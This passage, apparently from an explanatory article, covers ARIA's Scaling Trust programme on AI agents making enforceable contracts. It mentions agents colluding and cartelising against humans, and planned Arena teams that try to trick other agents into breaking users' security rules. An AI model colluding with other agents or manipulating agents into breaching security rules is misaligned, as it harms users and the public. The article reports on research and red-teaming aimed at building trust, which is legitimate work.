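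ARIA also sees uses too small for today's contracts. A delivery vehicle's agent might pay the agents of people on a quiet street a few pence for the pollution it causes, instead of obeying a ban or paying nothing. Because each resident's agent would name its own price, nobody would need a general formula for harm. Binding promises would also help agents that share a resource, since each could commit to taking less if the others did the same.

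The same tools would also help a cartel. Keppo and colleagues found that collusion often broke down when sellers differed, because some had more reason to undercut the others or couldn't detect a price cut. Having software enforce the agreement would remove both weaknesses. ARIA itself lists the danger that agents with cryptographic skills could "collude and cartelise against humans".

Direct agreements also leave out anyone who isn't party to them. Two agents can agree to take turns using a server and still slow it down for a third. A group of 1,000 agents contains 499,500 pairs, too many to manage through separate deals, and a deal among all 1,000 needs a way to stop any one agent from holding out. Drone suppliers exchange their plans directly, but they still need a shared index to find one another and a regulator that can require everyone to take part.

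ARIA considers programmable cryptography impractical for many uses at present, while secure hardware already works but gives weaker guarantees. A proof that a program ran correctly also doesn't show that its inputs were true. If a sensor reports the wrong pollution level, the van's agent will pay the wrong fee even though the program ran correctly. ARIA is funding research into ways to check such physical facts.

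Results from ARIA's *Scaling Trust* programme, which has nearly £50 million in funding, are still some way off. ARIA plans to open an "Arena", a site in Britain where competing agents will run small businesses that trade, operate machines and sell real products. It first aimed to open the site in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects to open it in early 2027. Some teams will take part only to trick other agents into breaking their users' security rules. In an exploratory project described in ARIA's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, Samuele Marro and colleagues studied whether agents that don't trust each other can design, negotiate and follow contracts on their own.

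Collision-avoidance equipment on airliners coordinates without a broker, but only because regulators required it and manufacturers built it to a common standard. Agents from rival companies would also need a common standard, and all of the companies would need a reason to adopt it.
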